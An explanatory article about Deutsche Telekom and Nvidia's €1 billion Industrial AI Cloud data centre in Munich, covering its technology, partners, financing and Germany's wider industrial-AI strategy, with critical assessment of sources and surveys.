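# The Industrial AI Cloud in Munich: Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia's €1 billion AI data centre

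## Background: AI data centres for rent and the companies behind this one

The Industrial AI Cloud is an underground data centre in Munich from which Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former state telephone monopoly, rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. Telekom opened it on 4 February 2026 in the Tucherpark district, beside the Eisbach stream. It has room for about 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia and cost about €1 billion, by Telekom's account. In November 2026 Telekom announced that it had sold all of this capacity and would add another floor for just under €250 million, raising the site's power from 12 to 20 megawatts (Le Maistre 2026, *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*). The company did not say when the extra chips would arrive (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*, "Sold out"). It had also not decided whether to build the much larger data centre that the European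 Union wants to support.

### What the machines do

An ordinary data centre runs many small, unrelated jobs, such as web shops, payrolls and e-mail. Most of them run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors also found in laptops, which work through tasks largely one after another. An AI data centre is built around GPUs (graphics processing units), which do many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for millions of pixels. GPUs also suit neural networks, because running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chip can calculate each entry of the result without waiting for the others.

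The Nvidia DGX B200 systems that Telekom installed in Munich are servers with eight GPUs each, and they stand in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a wardrobe. The wiring between the GPUs matters more than wiring does in an ordinary data centre. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the work over hundreds or thousands, which have to exchange intermediate results many times a minute. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Telekom planned 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable for Munich, according to Schindera in the company's November 2025 press release, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*.

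Keeping cables short means packing servers tightly, which makes it harder to supply power and remove heat. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws around 10 kilowatts, and one in an AI data centre around 60. In Munich the GPUs are grouped in pods of 512. Hirschfeld (2026) reported in *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* that each pod takes up 80 square metres and does the work of a 1,000-square-metre data centre. That comparison probably comes from Telekom and depends heavily on which older data centre is used. Dividing the site's 12 megawatts by its 10,000 chips gives a rough figure of 1.2 kilowatts per chip, about as much as a microwave oven running day and night. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove continuously, using water from the Eisbach. Owners who convert an old computer hall into an AI data centre therefore tend to run out of power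 and cooling long before they run out of floor space.

Customers use the chips for three sorts of work. One is training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to fit a large body of data. The Munich company Agile Robots wants to train what it calls a robotic foundation model, a general model for controlling robots. Its chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, says in Deutsche Telekom's *For a sovereign Germany* (2025) that the model relies on "vast amounts of data" and correspondingly large computing power. A big training run can occupy many chips for weeks and then stop.

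Inference is the use of a finished model to get answers. One example is predictive maintenance, which eeNews Europe listed among the cloud's intended uses in *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA announce Industrial AI Cloud for Germany*. A manufacturer first trains a model on years of vibration and temperature readings from its machines. It then feeds each new reading to the model, which estimates whether a bearing is about to fail. Each request takes very little computing, but the requests keep coming, and a late answer may be worthless.

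A simulation uses the equations that govern a physical object to calculate how it will behave. To test the shape of a car, engineers divide the air around it into millions of small cells and have a computer calculate, moment by moment, what flows from each cell to its neighbours. Siemens, the German engineering group, expects customers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW to run broadly similar simulations in Munich with digital twins. These are computer models of a real product, machine or factory on which engineers try out changes before making them. Such simulations don't strictly require AI, but they suit the same chips, and the two are increasingly combined. Schindera, for example, describes robots that learn their movements inside a physically accurate simulation.

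### Renting by the layer

Few industrial firms want to own machinery like this, so they rent it, and they can do so at four layers. The bottom layer is the building with its power supply and cooling. Some data-centre companies sell only that, and the customer brings the servers. At the second layer, the customer rents servers or a number of GPUs and installs its own software. The third layer is the cloud platform, software that makes the hardware easier to use by providing storage, access rights, ready-trained models and a scheduler that assigns jobs to free chips. For Munich, T-Systems (2025) advertised a scheduler called Run:AI together with Nvidia's own software package. The top layer consists of applications, such as simulation programs that engineers can use without knowing what a GPU is.

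Telekom sells at several of these levels. In *Europe's most modern AI factory*, Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member responsible for the project, says customers can book GPU computing power alone, computing power with pre-trained AI models, or a combination with managed services, where Telekom's staff do some of the operating work. The choice depends partly on the customer's skills. A firm with its own AI engineers will often want only the chips. Many mid-sized manufacturers have no such engineers, and Bernhard reports that Abolhassan said in November 2026 that they need advice, because it is not so simple to build an industrial application on a general-purpose model. Firms that buy these additional services usually become more dependent on the provider, since a firm can move its own software to another provider's chips more easily than it can replace an application its staff use every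 day.

Chips lose value whether or not they are computing, so a company that rents them out needs high utilisation, the share of capacity in use. Utilisation can differ from the share that customers have booked. If a carmaker reserved a hundred GPUs for a year and left half of them idle, those GPUs would be sold out but only 50% utilised. Public statements about Munich mix up the two measures. According to Kühn, in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, the data centre was "already operating at over a third of its capacity" when it opened. In November Abolhassan described it as "sold out", which refers to bookings. The news agency dpa, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, reported this as "fully utilised", a stronger claim that does not follow from what he said.

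### Why not simply use Amazon?

Most of the world's rented computing comes from hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon is building a campus in Indiana that will draw 2.2 gigawatts, about 110 times as much as the Munich data centre after its expansion. Hyperscalers also offer far more than GPUs, and a firm that already keeps its data with one of them has an obvious reason to run its AI there too.

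Customers still have commercial reasons to want another supplier. Relying on one weakens their bargaining position, and a specialist may have the right chips free when a larger company does not. Telekom stresses a political reason. The hyperscalers are American, and a European manufacturer may fear that a foreign authority could demand its design data, or that a dispute between governments could interrupt the service. Schindera says around 20% of companies had moved sensitive data from the cloud back to local storage by 2024/25, and attributes this to geopolitics. He gives no source for the figure, and firms also leave the cloud to save money, so it is weak evidence of demand for the Munich data centre.

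Such firms want what is usually called digital sovereignty, the ability to use and control digital systems without a foreign company or state being able to read the data or cut off the service. A data centre can protect against one of these dangers better than the other. *Quantum leap in German AI* reports Telekom's assurance that the data never leave Germany and that European employees administer them, but adds that the hardware comes from a US manufacturer.

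Telekom both competes and works with the hyperscalers. It runs over 180 data centres of its own around the world and sells ordinary cloud services jointly with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as ARY News reported in *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom to build €1-billion AI data centre in Munich*. A customer could sensibly buy Microsoft office software through Telekom and also rent chips in Munich for its crash simulations.

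Industrial AI is AI used to design, make and operate physical goods, as distinct from general chatbots. Abolhassan argues for it on the grounds that the United States and China already dominate chatbots, while Europe is strong in mechanical engineering, manufacturing, logistics and robotics and holds a lot of valuable data from them. The label fits the Munich data centre only loosely. T-Systems' product page, *Industrial AI Cloud*, lists public authorities and research institutions among the intended customers, and one of the first large projects there was training SOOFI, a general language model.

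### The companies

Deutsche Telekom, based in Bonn, emerged in 1995 from the telephone arm of the German post office. It is now Europe's largest telecommunications company by revenue and owns a majority of T-Mobile US. Its revenue was about €119 billion in 2025, so €1 billion is less than 1% of what it takes in each year. Deutsche Telekom's *Shareholder structure* puts the German state's stake at 28.59% as of 30 September 2026, with 14.22% held directly by the federal government and 14.37% through the state bank KfW. The combined stake was slightly lower at the end of 2025. It rose without the state buying any shares, because Telekom reduced its total number of shares in April 2026.

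The German state owns more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom but does not control it. According to *45 Related-party disclosures*, a note to the company's accounts, the state lost its majority at shareholders' meetings in 2016, when more of the other shareholders began to attend, and has since had only "a significant influence". At the data centre's opening, the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, presented the project as a sign that private investment was picking up. In November the Bavarian premier, Markus Söder, praised it as an investment without state money. His point concerns subsidies and leaves out the state's stake in the investor.

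T-Systems, Telekom's subsidiary for business IT, sells the Industrial AI Cloud. It also operates T Cloud, Telekom's general cloud platform, through which customers access the Munich chips. Abolhassan runs T-Systems and sits on Telekom's board.

Nvidia, the Californian chip designer led by its founder Jensen Huang, supplies the GPUs. It also supplies the software package on the servers and Omniverse, a set of software libraries for building digital twins of factories. Replacing Nvidia in Munich would therefore mean replacing this software as well as the chips.

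Polarise, a data-centre company from Paderborn in north-western Germany, is by far the smallest of the partners. It says it builds and runs the specialised infrastructure for the AI servers, while Telekom runs the cloud service on top. Polarise had already done similar work in Oslo, where, according to its announcement on Pressat, waste heat from the servers warms the nearby airport. There are plans to heat the Tucherpark the same way.

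SAP, Germany's largest software company, makes programs that many large firms use to manage their accounts, orders and staff. It contributes its own applications and the SAP Business Technology Platform, a set of tools for building and connecting business applications. According to Kühn, T-Systems is responsible for the infrastructure and platform, and SAP builds on them. The two companies market the combination as the "Deutschland-Stack". The German government uses the same name for its own planned set of standard technology for public administration.

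Siemens uses the data centre and also supplies software for it, having adapted its Simcenter simulation programs to run on the Munich chips so that other firms can rent the programs there. It also hopes to sell equipment and designs for data centres. Siemens board member Cedrik Neike said at the opening that Telekom would be among the first to test the company's blueprints for future AI gigafactories.

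### Three things called a factory

The word "factory" causes much confusion because companies and the EU use it for different things. Nvidia and Telekom call a data centre for AI an "AI factory", on the idea that data and electricity go in and trained models or answers come out. Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* defines the Munich one as "a highly specialized data center". The term implies no minimum size or official status.

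The EU's AI Factories are publicly funded centres, each built around a European supercomputer, that give firms and researchers computing time and help in using it. EuroHPC, the EU body for supercomputing, runs the programme. The Munich data centre is not part of it.

An AI gigafactory would be much bigger than either, with more than 100,000 GPUs according to ARY News. That is at least ten times as many as in the first stage in Munich. The EU wants industry to build and lead several gigafactories and would support them by buying computing time. Telekom calls the Munich centre one of the largest AI factories in Europe, but heise online, in *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, counted it among the smaller AI data centres then planned in Germany.

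Telekom itself caused some of the confusion between the Munich site and the gigafactories. When it announced the plan in June 2025, in *AI turbo for gigafactories*, it said the industrial cloud would pave the way for a gigafactory. ARY News then reported from the launch that the company hoped the Munich facility would become part of the EU programme. Schindera's release for the same launch contradicts this, describing the expansion in Munich as independent of the EU project. The release is more reliable because it is the company's own statement and because a site with 10,000 chips is too small to qualify. Telekom has in mind a separate, later building, probably also in Bavaria, which it will build only if it makes financial sense.

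## 2025: Germany's bet on AI for industry against the United States and China

Supporters of the Industrial AI Cloud justify it with a wider argument about how the German economy should respond to AI. Company heads and ministers made this argument in various forms during 2025 and 2026. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The United States and China lead in general AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and in computing power. Germany is unlikely to overtake them there.
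2. Germany has strong manufacturers, with engineering knowledge and machine data that foreign AI companies lack.
3. The next big gains from AI will come in production.
4. Germany should therefore compete in industrial AI, and it needs enough computing power to do so.

Nobody can yet test the forecast about production. Plenty of recent data covers the argument's other steps, and some of it counts against them.

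### Who made the case

*Der Deutschland Case* (2026), a study by the German internet industry association eco, says that German industry has had years of weak productivity growth and faces mounting foreign competition. It presents AI as a historic chance to renew the country's old strengths. At the Berlin launch of the Industrial AI Cloud in November 2025, Christian Piechnick, head of the robot-software company Wandelbots, said in a statement published by Deutsche Telekom that "Made in Germany" was no longer a mark of quality and that German firms had become too slow, too expensive and too inflexible. He saw AI in production as the way to catch up quickly.

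This complaint seems to conflict with talk of Germany's industrial strength, but both can be true if the engineering is still good and the problems are cost and speed. However, high costs also come from wages and energy prices, which AI won't lower much.

The best-known platform for the argument was "Made for Germany", an initiative that 61 companies and investors presented to Chancellor Friedrich Merz in July 2025. The heads of Deutsche Bank, Siemens, the publisher Axel Springer and the communications firm FGS Global founded it. According to Deutsche Bank's *61 companies launch “Made for Germany” initiative to boost Germany’s future* (2025), the members promised to invest €631 billion in Germany by 2028. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said the country could regain a leading economic role, above all in digitalisation and AI.

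The €631 billion includes investments that the companies had already planned, as well as research spending and contributions from foreign investors. Deutsche Bank described the new part only as "a three-digit billion amount", or at least €100 billion. By October 2025 the initiative had 105 members and a total of €735 billion (GTAI, *German Business Initiative to Invest 735 Billion Euros*, 2025). Sims and Huebner of Reuters reported in July 2026 that it had reached 139 members and more than €800 billion, and that the share of new money was still unclear. Part of the increase probably comes from investments that later members had already planned.

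Telekom and Nvidia were among the first 61 members of "Made for Germany", and Telekom calls the Munich data centre one of the initiative's first flagship projects. The €1 billion for Munich is less than 0.2% of the initiative's original pledge. "Made for Germany" gave the project publicity and political attention, but it can hardly have been the reason for it, because Telekom had announced its plan for an industrial cloud in June 2025, a month before the initiative began.

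The government's plan is the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025 and which covers six technologies, including AI. The federal research ministry's *Hightech Agenda Deutschland* sets the goal of making 10% of German economic output "AI-based" by 2030. That will be hard to check, since almost any product could count once its manufacturer uses AI somewhere. The agenda's *Technologie-Roadmap*, from May 2026, is more specific. It aims for more than half of small and mid-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2029, and for Germany to be a lead market for industrial AI by 2030, measured by market share.

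At the Berlin launch, the companies behind the Munich project made the same case as Piechnick, in friendlier terms. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Germany's engineering and industrial strengths "legendary" and said AI was supercharging them. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said Germany and Europe had everything they needed to play a leading role in industrial AI, and Busch predicted gains for companies of all sizes. All three companies sell products for the data centre, so their agreement is weak evidence for their case.

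Economy Minister Katherina Reiche has made this argument most openly. "We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models," she said in August 2026, according to *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026), but she thought Germany was very well placed in AI for machines and factories. At a government summit on 3 November 2026, she spoke about the prospects for "physical AI", meaning AI connected to machines, robots and production processes (Euronews, *Wirtschaftsministerin*, 2026). Six days later, at the announcement of the expansion in Munich, she said that the first wave of AI had changed how people process information and that the next would change how they produce things, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. She also called computing power "the location factor of our time", meaning that it helps decide where companies invest.

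### How many German factories use AI

Surveys put the share of German companies using AI between a fifth and three-fifths, depending on whom the researchers ask and what they count. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found the highest share, 59% of industrial firms in mid-2026, as osna.fm's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Surges in German Business Sector* reported. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, found 41% among companies with at least 20 employees, up from 17% a year earlier (*Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft*, 2026). Zimmermann (2026), in *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz vor allem in Unternehmen*, found only 20% among the small and mid-sized firms that the state bank KfW studies, with users concentrated among the larger firms and those that do research.

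All of these figures have risen fast, but they are a poor measure of AI use in factories, because a machine builder counts as a user even if only its sales staff use a chatbot to write e-mails. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that 24% of German workplaces used generative AI (which produces text and images) in 2025, up from 5% in 2023. Most of those workplaces relied on freely available tools, for which they do not need the Munich data centre, and only a minority trained their own models.

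Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026) surveyed 555 industrial companies with at least 100 employees about what they use in production. Of these companies, 40% already use AI there and another 38% plan to, while 45% use digital twins. Six percent use physical AI, which Bitkom defines as AI that enables machines or robots to carry out physical tasks on their own, and 28% plan to introduce it.

Even the 6% figure for physical AI may be too high. In the same survey, 6% of companies said they use humanoid robots, which Bitkom counts as one kind of physical AI. If both figures were right, practically every company with physical AI would have a humanoid robot, even though AI-guided robot arms are simpler and cheaper. Some respondents probably understood the terms loosely.

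In the same survey, about half of German manufacturers (51%) said they were ahead in using AI in production, while 46% said they were behind or had missed their chance. Asked which country leads in Industry 4.0, the German term for digitally connected production, 34% named China, 21% the United States and only 10% Germany, even though this is the field in which Germany is supposed to have its advantage. These are opinions, and managers may know their own plants better than they know Chinese factories.

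The government's own advisers have similar doubts. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which reviews German research policy, finds Germany's position in AI and microelectronics comparatively weak, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2026* (2026). EFI says Germany needs to catch up in both developing and applying key technologies. The lag in application matters more here, because the whole strategy depends on Germany being good at applying them.

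Money is another obstacle. In Bitkom's survey, 58% of the industrial firms agreed that the state of the economy would slow their digitalisation, 16 percentage points more than in 2025. Still, more firms planned to raise their Industry 4.0 spending in 2026 (27%) than to cut it (20%).

### Data that few can use

Reiche's argument relies heavily on data. In December 2026 she told a conference that Germany had the machines, the data and the companies, and that the race in industrial AI was still open, according to Knauth (2026) in *Künstliche Intelligenz*. German factories produce a lot of data, but Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), says they make little use of it.

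The reasons are practical. Suppose a manufacturer wants a model that predicts when a press will fail. One press records vibration a thousand times a second, while an older one from another supplier logs only its temperature, once a minute and in a different format. Nobody noted which readings came before a breakdown. Breakdowns are also rare, so a single plant may have only a handful of examples. Pooling data from fifty plants would help, but some of those belong to competitors, and the readings could reveal how fast and how well each plant produces.

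In the High-Tech Agenda, BMFTR lists high data quality among Germany's strengths and limited availability of data among its weaknesses, citing worries about trade secrets, uncertainty over data protection law and systems that don't work together. The roadmap of May 2026 calls data a current bottleneck. acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, adds that most automated systems in factories still follow fixed rules, and that digital twins are largely disconnected from the equipment they represent. Without live readings, a twin can help plan a production line but can't control it.

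Companies haven't done much better with the newer language models. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, surveyed about 1,500 firms in manufacturing and the information economy in March and April 2026. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* reports that firms mostly buy licences from commercial providers and generative AI enriched with a company's own data is still relatively uncommon.

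The government's main remedy is the data space, a set of shared technical and legal rules that lets each company decide who may see which of its data, and when. Reiche's ministry is also putting about €76 million into a new industrial AI project, in which Siemens leads a consortium with 27 partners from industry and research. Data spaces make sharing safer, but a company still needs a reason to share, and firms whose competitive advantage is their machine data have the least reason to do so.

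More computing power won't solve this directly, but it can help with simulation. Developers of physical AI often train it in simulations and on computer-generated examples, known as synthetic data (Bitkom, 2026). Simulation needs a lot of computing power but few shared factory records, which makes it one of the better arguments for a data centre like Munich's. It also weakens the claim that Germany has a special advantage, because American and Chinese companies can simulate factories too.

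### Competition from China

China is already competing in industrial AI, contrary to the argument's assumption that the two leading countries have largely left the field open. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half of the world total, and about 27,000 in Germany, 5% fewer than in 2023. Chinese robot makers also outsold their foreign competitors in China for the first time.

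China has far more factory workers than Germany, so the gap per worker is much smaller than eleven to one. Industrial robots can also work without AI; a welding robot, for example, usually repeats the same programmed movement. Even so, each installation gives Chinese robot makers more customers and experience, and they will have more machines to try AI on once it is good enough. They also have an early lead in humanoid robots. The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them from Chinese companies.

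The research ministry's High-Tech Agenda lists China's strategy in domain-specific AI as a risk. This is AI for particular industries, which is what Germany wants to specialise in. In Bitkom's industrial survey, 62% of firms reported fairly strong or very strong pressure from increased Chinese exports. The competition is a good reason for Germany to hurry, but it also suggests that China has a head start in the race Reiche describes as open.

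### The gap in computing power

The largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 was the one Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). It had 200,000 chips, 20 times Munich's 10,000, though most were of an older generation. It drew about 300 megawatts, 25 times Munich's initial 12, almost a year before Munich opened. Amazon's campus in Indiana will draw about seven times as much power as xAI's system did.

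Pilz and colleagues also found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a fraction of all such systems, and Chinese companies disclose little, so the Chinese share is especially uncertain. Telekom said its 10,000 chips would raise Germany's AI computing power by around 50%. If that is right, Germany previously had the equivalent of some 20,000 such chips, a tenth of the number at one xAI site.

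The spending is just as lopsided. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year. Some of that goes on warehouses and other non-AI projects, but the total would cover the cost of the Munich data centre roughly every two days. The Chinese internet company Alibaba promised in February 2025 to put 380 billion yuan (around €50 billion) into cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about €17 billion a year.

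Germany does not plan to close this gap. The government's roadmap aims to at least quadruple the country's capacity for AI and scientific supercomputing by 2030, measured by the power connected to the computers. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019, a pace at which they would quadruple in two years.

How much this matters depends on what the computers are for. A company that wants to build the best general model has to keep up with the largest data centres in the world, but a carmaker that wants to simulate crashes or train a model on readings from its paint shop needs far fewer chips, regardless of how many Amazon has in Indiana. If Germany follows the argument for leaving general models to others, a few well-run data centres of Munich's size might meet much of its need. A better test is whether German firms have projects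 they cannot carry out for lack of chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether Germany is short of AI computing capacity. The research ministry thinks the country has good AI computing for research but a gap in sovereign infrastructure for commercial use. Telekom's announcement in November 2026 that Munich was sold out also suggests a shortage, although not all of that demand was for industrial AI. But in July 2025, four months before he praised the Industrial AI Cloud in Berlin, Busch told a newspaper that Europe was not then short of computing capacity and that the problem was getting at its data. Klein, interviewed with him, warned against simply copying America's spending on data centres. Both have since joined the Munich project. They may think Germany needs both data and chips, but in the interview they put data first.

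### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

Busch and Klein blamed much of this on European law, mainly the EU's data rules and the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to how much harm it could do. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. In a factory, these are chiefly AI safety components in machines that need an independent safety check before sale. An AI system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close could count as high-risk. Its maker would have to manage and document the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system.

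Manufacturers objected that EU machinery law already required them to prove that such a machine is safe, so they would have to do much of the work twice. The argument for keeping the AI Act's requirements is that older safety rules were written for machines whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. A system that has learned from examples may fail in a situation nobody thought to test and injure the worker beside the robot arm.

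In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year for requirements on AI built into products such as machines, which were due to apply from August 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to August 2028. They also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope, so requirements for AI in machines will come through the machinery rules instead. Industry got most of what it had asked for on machines, though the Commission can still write AI safety requirements into those rules.

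Reiche has since spoken more favourably of the AI Act, saying in August 2026 that it creates a good foundation for industrial AI. Her government also wants test centres by 2028, partly to show that companies can work with the law. The debate is now about how the EU will promote industrial AI. At the end of November 2026, Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy for this and called for concrete steps to carry it out.

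The AI Act probably explains little of the slow progress so far. Many common industrial uses of AI, such as predicting wear or spotting faulty parts, are not normally classed as high-risk. The strict requirements for machines that are high-risk had not yet taken effect when companies were complaining about them. Uncertainty about future rules can put off investment, but the 2026 surveys give at least as much reason to blame weak finances and unusable data.

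### Could general models do the job anyway?

A deeper objection to the strategy is that industrial AI may not remain a separate field. Software companies once built separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, and general language models now do all three. The same could happen in factories. A model trained on large amounts of text, images and video may need only a few examples to handle a new task, which would make a large store of specialist data much less valuable. Google DeepMind took a step in this direction in March 2025 with Gemini Robotics, which extends its general Gemini model to control robots. If such models become good enough, the country that leads in general AI will also lead in industrial AI, and German factories will buy their AI from its companies.

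The usual reply is that the model is only one part of a working machine. Bitkom argues that physical AI creates value only when mechanics, sensors, models, software, data flows and safe operating procedures work together, and Germany has companies that are good at several of these. AI in a factory also has to meet requirements that a chatbot doesn't. A control system may have to react within milliseconds, and one that is right 99% of the time could still ruin hundreds of parts in a shift. A general model was trained on few examples of how a particular grinding machine behaves when its bearings wear out, because those readings are not on the internet.

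This reply is fairly convincing for the control of machines. It is weaker for the office work around them, such as writing control software, reading manuals or planning maintenance, where general models are already useful and German firms already buy them. It also doesn't settle who would profit. A German machine builder could put an American model into its machines and keep selling them at a good profit, or the model's owner could raise its prices until most of that profit was gone.

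Alongside its targets for industrial AI, the government's roadmap of May 2026 calls for at least three European laboratories for frontier AI (the most advanced general models) by 2028. It also calls for a leading AI model, system or tool from Germany, or from Europe with German participation, by 2030.

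## June to November 2025: the €1 billion agreement and who does what

Nvidia announced the project on 11 June 2025 at its conference in Paris. Nvidia (2025) said it was building "the world's first industrial AI cloud for European manufacturers" in Germany, with 10,000 GPUs, but later in the announcement it said it was only "helping build" the data centre. The announcement did not mention Deutsche Telekom or say who was funding "this investment".

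Two days later, Deutsche Telekom said that Nvidia would provide the chips and other hardware, while Telekom would handle data centres, operations, sales, security and AI services. The cloud was to be running by 2026 at the latest. Hacker, writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, reported that Huang had meanwhile travelled on to Germany to discuss the plan with Chancellor Merz, and described the 10,000 GPUs as a first phase. Neither company gave a price, named a city, or mentioned Polarise or SAP.

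RCR Wireless (2025) later reported that the summer plan had a third partner, the Canadian investment company Brookfield. Neither Nvidia nor Telekom named Brookfield in June, and Telekom did not list it among the partners in November. Either Brookfield dropped out early or the report was wrong.

The second announcement came on 4 November 2025 in a former gasometer in Berlin. Huang and Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, shared the stage with the research minister, Dorothee Bär, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. By then the companies had chosen the underground floors of a former bank building in Munich as the site, put the cost at €1 billion and scheduled the start for the first quarter of 2026. Polarise and SAP had also joined the project.

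Other details had also changed since June. The number of GPUs had gone from 10,000 to "up to 10,000". In June the cloud was for manufacturers, but Schindera now also described a joint offer with SAP for public institutions, and plans by the American AI search company Perplexity to answer German users' questions from Munich. The companies that Telekom named no longer included Neura Robotics, a German robot maker that Hacker had presented as a user in June, but they did include Agile Robots, another German robot maker.

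The speakers in Berlin were more modest about the project's size than the phrase "world's first" suggests. Höttges spoke of "testing the waters" to find out whether Telekom could compete in the AI data centre market, according to heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich*. Huang said €1 billion was not a huge sum for companies like Nvidia and Telekom. Bär asked whether it was enough and answered, "Of course not."

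### Who owns the building and who runs it

Telekom doesn't own the Munich data centre's building or rent it directly from the owners, though it usually presents the data centre as its own. The building is in the Tucherpark, which belongs to the German asset manager Commerz Real and the American property investor Hines. In October 2025 they signed a 13-year lease with Polarise for the former data centre of HypoVereinsbank, a Munich bank, as Commerz Real's *Bavaria's first AI factory opens in Tucherpark* (2026) reports.

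Polarise converted the site and operates its power supply and cooling. T-Systems runs and sells the Industrial AI Cloud hosted there. Nvidia supplies the hardware and its software, and SAP supplies the platform for business applications.

Commerz Real calls T-Systems the "anchor user" of the first stage. In property, an anchor is the large customer whose commitment makes a project worth building. Polarise probably needed one, since without a customer like Telekom, few lenders would finance an AI data centre run by a company barely a year old.

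Telekom and Polarise are both described as operating the data centre, and each does operate a different layer of it. Polarise has to repair a failed cooling pump, for example, while T-Systems deals with customers who can't log in or jobs that won't start. If a pump failure stopped a carmaker's simulation, the carmaker would complain to T-Systems, which would have to turn to Polarise. Contracts between the companies presumably set how fast Polarise must respond and who pays for the lost time, but the companies have not published them.

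They also haven't said how long T-Systems has committed to the site. Polarise owes rent until about 2038. Polarise carries most of the risk of an empty basement if T-Systems can leave after five years, but Telekom carries it if T-Systems has signed for the full 13. Either way, the lease will probably outlast the first chips by many years, and somebody will have to pay for extra power lines and cooling if the replacement chips need them.

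Telekom may also have to share the site. Polarise (2026) says it also offers capacity in Munich for its own AI cloud, but not how much. That makes it a competitor of Telekom, its largest known customer there. There can't have been much room for this in the first stage, because Commerz Real puts the capacity of the whole building at around 10,000 GPUs, the same number Telekom gives for the Industrial AI Cloud alone.

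### What the €1 billion consists of

Deutsche Telekom calls the project "a one-billion-euro partnership", a phrase that doesn't specify how much of the money is Telekom's. *ITC Giants Pair to Build Massive Sovereign German Data Center*, published by the federal trade agency GTAI, describes it as a joint investment of over €1 billion by Nvidia and Telekom. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom's hot streak continues*, Höttges put Nvidia's share of the investment at "about half" and said that Telekom was investing in the data centre, connectivity, software and security, and the cloud infrastructure.

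Chips are missing from his list of what Telekom pays for. In June, too, Telekom had put the chips and hardware on Nvidia's side. The likeliest reading is therefore that Nvidia's half is the hardware. But that still allows very different deals:

- Nvidia could own the chips and take a share of the income from renting them out. It would then lose money if customers stayed away.
- Nvidia could sell the chips to Telekom at a discount or on credit, and count the discount or the loan as its investment.
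- Telekom could simply be paying Nvidia about €500 million for hardware. Nvidia would then be an ordinary supplier, and "investment" would be the wrong word.

How the companies value the hardware also matters. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, has been above 70% in recent years. Chips and servers priced at €500 million would therefore cost Nvidia less than €150 million to supply, so even if it gave them away, it would spend well under half of the total.

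Besides hardware, Nvidia contributes a blueprint for designing AI data centres, which it said in June the builders would follow. It has also persuaded makers of engineering software such as Siemens, Ansys and Cadence to adapt their programs to its chips. Without those programs, Telekom would have little for mechanical engineers to run on its processors. Nvidia would have done most of this work anyway, though, because it helps to sell chips everywhere.

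The known parts of the bill look like this:

| Part | Who pays, as far as is known | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Commerz Real and Hines, who receive rent from Polarise | None |
| Power, cooling and fit-out | Polarise, partly with a loan; possibly also Telekom | Loan of up to €117 million, which also covers other projects |
| GPUs and servers | Probably Nvidia, on unknown terms | None; Nvidia's total share is "about half" of €1 billion |
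| Connections, cloud platform, software and security | Telekom | None |

The second row leaves unclear what Telekom is paying for. Höttges said Telekom was investing in the data centre, but Polarise holds the lease and borrowed money to fit out the site. Telekom may have paid for some of the equipment directly. It may also be counting the fees it will owe Polarise, because accounting rules often require a company to record a long lease as an asset from the start. In that case, part of the €1 billion would be fees Telekom has yet to pay.

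Deutsche Telekom can afford the experiment if its half is about €500 million. The group invested €16.9 billion in 2025, excluding radio spectrum, so that half would be about 3% of one year's investment.

Dividing €1 billion by 10,000 GPUs gives about €100,000 per GPU, which covers more than the chip itself. If Nvidia's half is all hardware, each GPU and its share of the server account for about €50,000. Polarise's entire loan would add less than €12,000 per GPU. The rest has to cover storage, fibre-optic connections, software and security, and perhaps several years of rent, electricity or staff.

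The expansion that Telekom announced in November 2026 makes the original €1 billion look even less like a price. Bernhard reports that Telekom is doubling the number of chips for just under €250 million. If that means another 10,000 chips, the expansion will cost about €25,000 per chip, compared with €100,000 for the original agreement. Either some of the first €1 billion must have gone on things that Telekom doesn't need to buy again, or the new figure leaves out costs that Nvidia or Polarise will bear.

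### How private is it?

In November 2025 Telekom called the project "a purely private-sector initiative". Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, used the same words and added that the data centre was "not a government measure". GTAI describes it as privately funded.

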